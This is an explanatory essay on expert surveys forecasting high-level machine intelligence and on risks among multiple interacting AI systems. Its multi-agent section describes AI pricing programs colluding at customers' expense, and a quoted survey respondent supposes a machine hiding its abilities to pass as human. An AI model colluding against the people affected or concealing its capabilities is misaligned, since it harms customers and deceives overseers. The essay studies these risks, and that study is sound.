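# Expert forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, and what uncertain timing means for risks among multiple AI systems

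## What the forecasts are about, and what can go wrong among several AI systems

High-level machine intelligence is AI that can do every kind of work better and more cheaply than people can. Researchers have polled one another on when it will arrive, under this name and others, since at least 1973, and their answers still differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which AI researchers' pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every human occupation by 2116.

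In the meantime, more and more AI systems will deal with one another on behalf of different people, companies and states. Some of the failures that could follow may take years of research to understand, let alone prevent. How should anyone prepare for them when informed forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to next century?

### The milestones

Forecasts vary partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind. The strictest of the common ones is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace and colleagues defined it for their survey respondents as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" excludes tools that only make a human worker faster. The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It also asked them to consider what is feasible,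 whether or not anyone has adopted it, so HLMI could exist while most people still had jobs.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no such settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A machine that could do all office work but could not fix a sink might meet this definition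 but would not meet the one for HLMI. The same is true of a machine that could do everything but cost twice as much as human workers.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, follows Holden Karnofsky in defining it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, loosely defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. He chose that point because most plans ought to produce their benefits before it. A reader objected that nobody would be able to tell when AI had reached it. Ord replied that a more precise test, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, would leave forecasters arguing over the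 last 1% of those jobs, which has little to do with the danger. Both have a point, since forecasts of a vague milestone are hard to score and a precise milestone may track the wrong thing.

Changing the threshold can move a forecast date by decades, even when forecasters agree about progress. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people do for pay. The respondents' median forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. On these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. A news report could accurately give the survey's date as either 2043 or 2068, depending on the threshold.

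In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded.

### How to read a forecast

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A fuller answer gives a probability for each of several years. Here is an invented example, from a forecaster called Ana at the end of 2026:

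| HLMI has arrived by the end of | 2029 | 2033 | 2040 | 2055 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Joining these points gives a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that HLMI has arrived by each year. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100%, since Ana may think that HLMI will never come. Subtracting an earlier value from a later one gives the chance that HLMI arrives between them, which is 20% for the four years from 2030 to 2033 and 15% for the thirty-five years after 2055.

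Ana's median is 2040, the year by which she thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived. The single year she considers most likely is earlier, somewhere between 2029 and 2033, when her cumulative probability rises fastest, at about five percentage points a year. Even so, she gives only a 30% chance that HLMI will have arrived by 2033. Her median is later than her most likely year because the forecast is lopsided, since HLMI cannot arrive before today but there is no limit to how late it might arrive.

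Her 80% interval runs from 2029, her 10% point, to 2090, her 90% point. She gives a 10% chance to an earlier date and a 10% chance to a later date or never. Someone who heard only "2040" from her would probably picture a date in the late 2030s or early 2040s, and would badly underestimate her uncertainty.

The width of Ana's interval measures her own uncertainty, not disagreement between people. Real forecasters can be as unsure as she is. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. Suppose instead that Ben is certain HLMI will arrive in 2031 or 2032, and Carla is certain it will arrive in 2089 or 2090. The average of their two curves climbs to 50% by the end of 2032 and stays there until the end of 2088, so it looks like the forecast of one very uncertain person. An average of many forecasts therefore cannot by itself show whether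 the experts are individually uncertain or disagree with each other.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers that Grace and colleagues had collected and got a median probability of 20% for full automation by 2048. A quarter of the experts put it below 1%, and another quarter above 60%. Few of them seem to realise how widely they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

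If experts disagree because some of them know something the others don't, finding out why they disagree could narrow the range of forecasts. But it may not narrow it much. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Ord goes further and treats lasting disagreement as a reason for everyone to hold a wide forecast, because a narrow one implies that many equally well-informed people are almost certainly wrong. That seems right for most onlookers, but less so for a forecaster with good evidence that the others have not seen.

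### Failures that take more than one system

Multi-agent risk is risk that arises from the interaction of several AI systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it includes hazards that are absent when each system operates alone, so a developer who tests systems one at a time can miss them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. A chatbot that gives its user bad medical advice is therefore not an example, even if many people use it.

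One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would be a nuisance. If most diners had one, every restaurant would look fully booked in the afternoon and might be half empty in the evening, even though each assistant had done what its user wanted.

That evening would be a cooperation failure, an outcome that is worse for all parties than another they could have reached. Clifton uses the term for destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas, where everyone does better if everyone cooperates but self-interest can lead each party not to. Multi-agent risk is a broader category that also includes collusion, in which systems cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

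The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies share a data link and that each has put an AI system in charge of its traffic. The owners have agreed on a quota. To cooperate is to stay within it, and to defect is to exceed it. With the payoffs that Clifton uses, read here as hours of delay per day, the possible results are:

| | System B cooperates | System B defects |
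|---|---|---|
| **System A cooperates** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −3, B: 0 |
| **System A defects** | A: 0, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If system B cooperates, system A's owner loses one hour a day if A cooperates and none if A defects. If B defects, A's owner loses three hours if A cooperates and two if A defects. Defecting therefore saves A's owner an hour whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both systems defect, and each owner loses two hours a day, when each would have lost only one if both systems had cooperated.

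Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither system can gain by changing its choice alone. A system that went back to the quota while the other ignored it would lose three hours instead of two. This is the only equilibrium in the game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either system could save an hour by ignoring the quota.

Neither system has malfunctioned, misunderstood its instructions or turned against its owner. Both are fully aligned, in the sense that each acts on the values and preferences of whoever it works for, but this does not solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar.

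A promise to respect the quota would not help either, since each side would still save an hour by breaking it. A penalty would help if it were worse for the offender than an hour's delay, because cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the other system did. If nobody can detect a breach and impose the penalty, the parties have a commitment problem, meaning they cannot make a believable promise to keep an agreement. Arms races often have this structure, since both sides would be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm alone.

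The example proves that faithful systems can produce a bad result, but it doesn't show how often they will. Clifton notes that many real interactions are too complicated for a table like this one because the parties have private information, negotiate over long periods and watch each other to some extent. Some of these features make cooperation easier, but others, especially private information, can make it harder.

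### Why the date matters

Whether preparation is finished in time depends on when advanced AI arrives. Engineers might, for example, want a reliable way to test how AI systems behave towards each other before HLMI arrives. Under Ana's forecast, the work has a 10% chance of coming too late if it takes until the end of 2029, a 30% chance if it takes until the end of 2033, and a 50% chance if it takes until 2040. A planner who knew only Ana's median would think that a project ending in 2033 had seven years to spare. Ord thinks waiting for a firmer date won't help, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

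HLMI may also be the wrong deadline for preparation. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of advanced AI agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to military commanders, and Clifton expects that catastrophic cooperation failures could occur even among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools. Some of the preparation therefore has to be finished before any of the milestones above is reached.

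Beliefs about the date also matter, whether or not they are correct, because they change how rivals behave. Suppose that the two companies with the shared link deal with each other every day, and that each system will stop cooperating for good once the other has broken the quota. A company whose system breaks it now saves one hour today but loses one hour on every later day, so it gains overall only if it expects, on average, less than one more day of dealings. Two AI developers who have agreed to test their systems thoroughly before release face a similar choice. If both expect to compete for decades, each could lose many years of mutual restraint by cutting the testing. The temptation to cut it grows if both think that whoever is ahead next year will win outright, because they then expect little future restraint to lose.

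A forecast that advanced AI is near can also be an argument for restraint. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A developer who accepted their forecast but doubted that rivals would stop could decide to speed up instead.

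## The 2012–2013 poll by Müller and Bostrom

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from a 2012–2013 poll of AI experts by the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. They had several earlier polls to build on, but most were small and no two covered quite the same milestone.

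### Earlier polls

The oldest dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, summarised the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, apparently choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which total only 62%. These are almost certainly head counts, since Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the number of respondents at 63. If so, 18 people expected such a machine within 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

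That answer was cautious for a field with a reputation for early overconfidence. Grace points out that almost every later survey produced a shorter median wait, usually 30 to 40 years. The widely spaced answer options may explain some of the difference, because someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Despite this caution, 37 of the 62 respondents guessed too early. Michie didn't rely on the numbers, and wrote that forecasts of machine intelligence still had no objective basis.

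In July 2006, the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project there that launched the field. Every surviving participant of the 1956 meeting attended, along with a group of graduate students. The audience voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "more than 50 years" and another 50 were for "never". Only nine people expected it within 25 years.

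The "never" vote probably overstates how many of them thought the goal impossible. The audience also voted that day on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% chose "never". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some voters took "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness, which would explain the difference. He also thought that many of the voters were students, not experts.

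Researchers who were trying to build general intelligence gave much earlier dates. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance of AI reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing as human in conversation (the Turing test) and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality science. Respondents disagreed about the order of these milestones. One, quoted in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass for a person.

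*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies collected at another conference in January 2011. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Respondents also gave a median 64.5% chance that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the exercise "with a large grain of salt".

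The economist Robin Hanson instead asked about ten AI experts, informally, how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the past twenty years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of these polls, reports that about half the answers were between 5% and 10%, and that nearly all the rest were lower, except in subfields that had already passed human level. At 10% every twenty years, covering the full distance would take 200 years. People may judge past progress in their own specialty better than the future of the entire field, but Hanson's estimate holds only if progress continues at a steady rate.

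### The definition and the questions

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample, and invited four groups:

- **PT-AI:** participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many were sceptical of claims that progress would be easy.
- **AGI:** participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, held together in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
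- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. Anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both, so there may have been slightly fewer than 170 separate respondents.

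The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they thought "human-level intelligence" was hard to define and put some researchers off, while "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have associated the poll with particular camps. They hoped that a new term, defined by what the machine can do, would let people answer without first arguing about what intelligence is.

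The definition didn't entirely work. One expert replied that he could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom also later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom had already used the abbreviation "HLMI" for *human-level* machine intelligence, which had to be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, Bostrom went back to "human-level" when he presented the 2012–2013 results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

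The poll's definition of high-level machine intelligence was less demanding than those in most later surveys. A machine that matched the average worker in 60% of professions would have qualified, even if it cost ten times as much as the worker. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the next large survey, made this definition stricter by requiring the machine to handle every task, and Grace and colleagues later reused the stricter version. The dates from the two polls are therefore not directly comparable.

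Respondents first chose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom put this question first so that people would think about what HLMI involves before estimating when it would arrive. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%, compared with 40% for artificial neural networks. Nearly 18%, or about 30 people, chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two later said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%. Some of the others must have misread a question or skipped the questions about dates.

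Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". They were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts were meant to exclude risks such as a war halting research.

### The answers

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Mean year for 50% |
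|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The groups' median dates for a 10% chance of HLMI all fell within four years of each other. For a 90% chance, the AGI group's median was only five years earlier than that of the TOP100, the most-cited authors. These two groups differed much more about what would follow. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 respondent gave 50%. On average, the AGI group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% for the TOP100.

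For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The median is the middle answer when the dates are in order, so it is the same whether the latest answer is 2100 or 4000, but the mean rises with every extra year. The poll had about 160 answers for this probability, so changing a single one from 2040 to 3000 would have raised the mean by six years. Very early answers could not balance the very late ones, because nobody could choose a year before 2012.

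An extreme answer shifts the mean more in a small group. The EETN group's mean date for a 90% chance was 2292, two centuries after its median. With 26 replies, one person changing their answer from 2093 to 5000 would raise the mean by more than a century. The choice between mean and median can also change the order of the groups. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than the TOP100 group's, but its mean date was one year later.

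An answer of "never" can't be averaged, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the means. Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% level, seven for the 50% level and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% level. Someone can tick "never" at the 90% level and still think HLMI is likely. A person who sees an 80% chance that HLMI will eventually come should tick "never" there, because the probability doesn't reach 90% in any year. Leaving such people out makes the experts look more confident than they were.

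The published medians seem to leave out respondents who answered "never", although a median can include them by treating "never" as later than any year. If they were left out, including them would hardly change the median date for a 50% chance, because the midpoint of the ranked answers would move by only three or four people. For a 90% chance, it would move by 14 people, so the true median is probably later than 2075. The abstract's statement that experts see a nine in ten chance by 2075 also leaves out the one respondent in six who thought the chance would never get that high.

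The three overall medians may not match any one person's forecast either, because the middle respondent may be different at each probability level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Müller and Bostrom collected probability distributions but analysed them only with descriptive statistics. Later researchers combined whole distributions instead.

### Who answered

Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the Oxford ones. Participants in these conferences sent 115 of the 170 replies. They knew who was running the poll, and the invitation said that the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence. People who thought the subject was nonsense had little reason to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of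 time".

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether other sceptics had also not responded. They randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by email. Three then responded. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was far too small for confidence. It also leaves out the 25 who still did not respond, who are the most likely to agree with Dreyfus.

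The overall date depends heavily on the mix of groups. The AGI group made up 42% of the replies, and its median year for a 50% chance is also the median for the whole poll. Without it, the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the other three groups' medians all lie in that range. Averaging the four groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, produces 2047. The abstract's "around 2040-2050" is a fairer summary than the single year.

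Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the AGI researchers had made the poll's median date earlier, and surveyed other groups in early 2017 using the same definition. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics researchers. Among readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI, it was 2039, almost the same as among Müller and Bostrom's experts.

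Walsh was right about the AGI group, but it accounts for only about half of the 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061, since the TOP100 group's estimate was 2050, still 11 years earlier than 2061. The format of Walsh's survey may explain some of the rest. It offered eight options instead of a free choice of year, and it asked for dates only after respondents had judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have reminded them how much some jobs involve. It is also uncertain whether the AGI researchers were the biased group. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, points out that their optimism could come from a better understanding of the problem as well as from selection.

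Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, also doubted the poll. In March 2016 he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive. Walsh reports that none of the 80 who replied said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Most of these answers are consistent with Müller and Bostrom's results. A person with the poll's median views, who saw an even chance of HLMI by 2040 and only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years after that, would also have chosen "more than 25 years". The main difference is the "never" answers, though Etzioni was asking about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than HLMI.

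Other polls gave dates similar to Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts found that every poll before 2016 that asked when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had a median between 2035 and 2050. But several of these polls drew on the same few conferences, and Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between the groups of 2009 and 2011, so some of the agreement comes from the same people giving the same answer twice. Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions of AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them, and their own median was 27 years ahead.

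Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions, and the poll is now mainly useful as a record of what these groups believed in 2012 and 2013. The median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, when no machine could carry out most human professions. That outcome had a 90% chance if the 10% forecast was right and a 99% chance if the right figure was 1%, so it barely favours one over the other. A respondent who gave the median dates had put 40% on the years from 2023 to 2040 and 50% on later years or never. After 2022 passed without HLMI, and with no other news, her chance of HLMI by 2040 should have fallen from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%.

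## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2023

The research project AI Impacts polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 results, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that the dates they expect have moved closer again. The 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and Sarma and colleagues still relied on its forecast dates in April 2026.

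AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at a leading venue for AI research, whereas Müller and Bostrom relied largely on participants in their own conferences. The survey's questions have hardly changed since 2016, so comparing its waves shows how opinion has moved. But changing the wording of a question can shift the expected date by much more than it shifted between 2016 and 2023.

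### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take the survey. It received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to about 20,000 people, about 15% of whom took part.

Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, explained the recruitment in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, pays respondents (typically $50 each) and sends repeated reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of the people contacted responded to the first invitation, and reminders raised the response rate to about 17%. AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to reply. In 2023 the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

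Before each launch, test respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they think the questions mean. Each respondent to the real survey then sees a random subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Some critics wrongly concluded from response counts like those for HLMI and FAOL that most respondents had skipped the difficult questions.

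Random assignment also lets researchers test how the questions affect the answers. Groups that saw different versions of a question should have held much the same mix of opinions. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording or the surrounding questions must be responsible.

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years framing, in which they give the chance that the milestone will arrive within set numbers of years. For HLMI these were 10, 20 and 40 years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each person keeps the same framing throughout. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three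 points and averaged the curves to get an aggregate forecast.

### The dates

The aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance of each milestone by these years:

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An earlier page, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, puts the 2022 date for HLMI at 2059. The difference is probably rounding, since both sources give the wait as 37 years. The same page reports that the wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016, when it was 45 years. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date had moved only about two years earlier.

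The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, cutting the wait from 37 years to 24. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 10% date moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. AI Impacts had added four venues to the sample, but the shift reflected a real change in researchers' views. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, and that the change among people given the fixed-probabilities framing was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0001).

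Their views on specific tasks changed less. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, and 32 of these had appeared in identical form in 2022. The expected dates for those 32 moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a task expected in eight years cannot move 13 years closer. But the shift was also proportionally smaller for most of the tasks, since the wait for HLMI fell by about a third and one year is a much smaller share of the wait for most of them. Researchers seem to have changed their long-term expectations for AI more than their near-term ones.

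The FAOL date swung more widely than the HLMI date. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Small changes of opinion can move the FAOL date a long way because its forecast probability rises slowly. The 2023 aggregate forecast put the probability of FAOL at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, an increase of about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, if every respondent raised their probabilities by five points, the 50% date would come about ten years earlier. The HLMI forecast rose about two points a year between its 10% and 50% dates, so the same change would move its 50% date by only two or three years.

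The 2023 survey's larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion than the 2022 survey did, but the researchers still disagreed, partly along geographic lines. In all three waves, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years away for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group. Both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. Whatever the cause, the aggregate date depends partly on where the respondents went to university.

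Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019, between the first two waves, and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked researchers about human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do almost every task people can do now. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. For HLMI, a stricter milestone, the AI Impacts surveys put the 50% date at 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2060 in the 2022 wave. The easier milestone should come sooner, so the near-identical dates suggest that many respondents do not pay close attention to the definition.

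Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, which avoids the problem that separate samples may contain different kinds of people. The respondents' aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that they had come to expect slower progress. Like the other results, it gives no sign that, before 2022, researchers had begun to expect HLMI sooner.

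AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The median chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years and 80% within 30. These medians were the same as in 2016, except that the 60% had been 50%, even though respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner.

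### Tasks and occupations

The gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is hard to defend. FAOL arrives when it is possible to build machines that outperform people in every occupation and cost less. HLMI covers "every task", including any that belong to no occupation, so it should arrive at the same time as FAOL or later. Yet in every wave, the aggregate forecasts put HLMI more than 60 years before FAOL.

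The FAOL definition refers to machines that could be built, whether or not anyone builds them, and both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The common explanation that FAOL also requires companies to put the machines to work is therefore mistaken. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe FAOL as needing "not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption anyway. If so, their answers measure something other than FAOL as AI Impacts defined it.

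The two questions do differ in one condition, since only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who were free to imagine wars or economic collapse might well have given later dates for FAOL. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. The HLMI forecast gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it must be near 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is 10%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have had to see about a two-thirds chance that some disaster would halt AI research in time to prevent FAOL by 2037, which few people can have believed in 2023.

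The questions just before FAOL are a more plausible explanation. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. This occupation was still fresh in their minds when they answered the FAOL question. Respondents asked about HLMI did not get these questions first. The 70 occupations in Walsh's survey may have had the same effect.

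The word "task" may also make people think of something smaller than a job, such as writing a program or translating a page. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the definition of HLMI sets a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. Respondents who had office work in mind would have given dates that are too early for HLMI as defined. Those who had just been thinking about surgeons would be less likely to overlook physical work.

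Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. To test whether question order is responsible, AI Impacts could ask some respondents about FAOL without first asking about specific occupations, and ask others about HLMI after the occupation questions. If the forecast dates depended on whether respondents had considered the occupations first, and not on which of the two wordings they saw, question order would explain the gap. That still would not settle which date to believe, because thinking about the hardest cases first is a sensible way to forecast when the last job will be automated, but it can also make people dwell on obstacles and overlook ways around them.

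*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median FAOL answers in the 2016 wave were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. These round numbers look rough, and seem to reflect a feeling that full automation is remote more than a calculation. Half of the respondents individually put an even chance a century or more away, so the late date isn't just a product of how AI Impacts averages the curves.

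AI Impacts estimated the same date in a third way, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Hanson's informal version of this question had implied a wait of around 200 years.

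This seems to favour the earlier date, but the 19 years is the median across areas of AI, and machines will not be able to do every task until the slowest area has caught up. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a steady pace, and 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their career there, against 17% who said the first half.

Quoting 2047 alone as the date that AI researchers expect is misleading, because there is no good reason to discard either set of answers. This is one reason Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions in a single forecast.

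### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The other framing effect is smaller but in some ways stranger, because the milestone stays the same. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 40% within 20, 50% within 25 and 70% within 40. In the fixed-years framing, she would answer 10%, 40% and 70%. In the fixed-probabilities framing, her first two answers would be 10 years for a 10% chance and 25 years for a 50% chance. All these points lie on one curve, so the framing should not affect her forecast.

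Theframing of the question greatly affects the forecasts. In 2023, the forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years under the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years under the fixed-years framing. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups. Had AI Impacts used only one framing, it would have reported a date of about 2040 or about 2057. The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not an accident of one sample.

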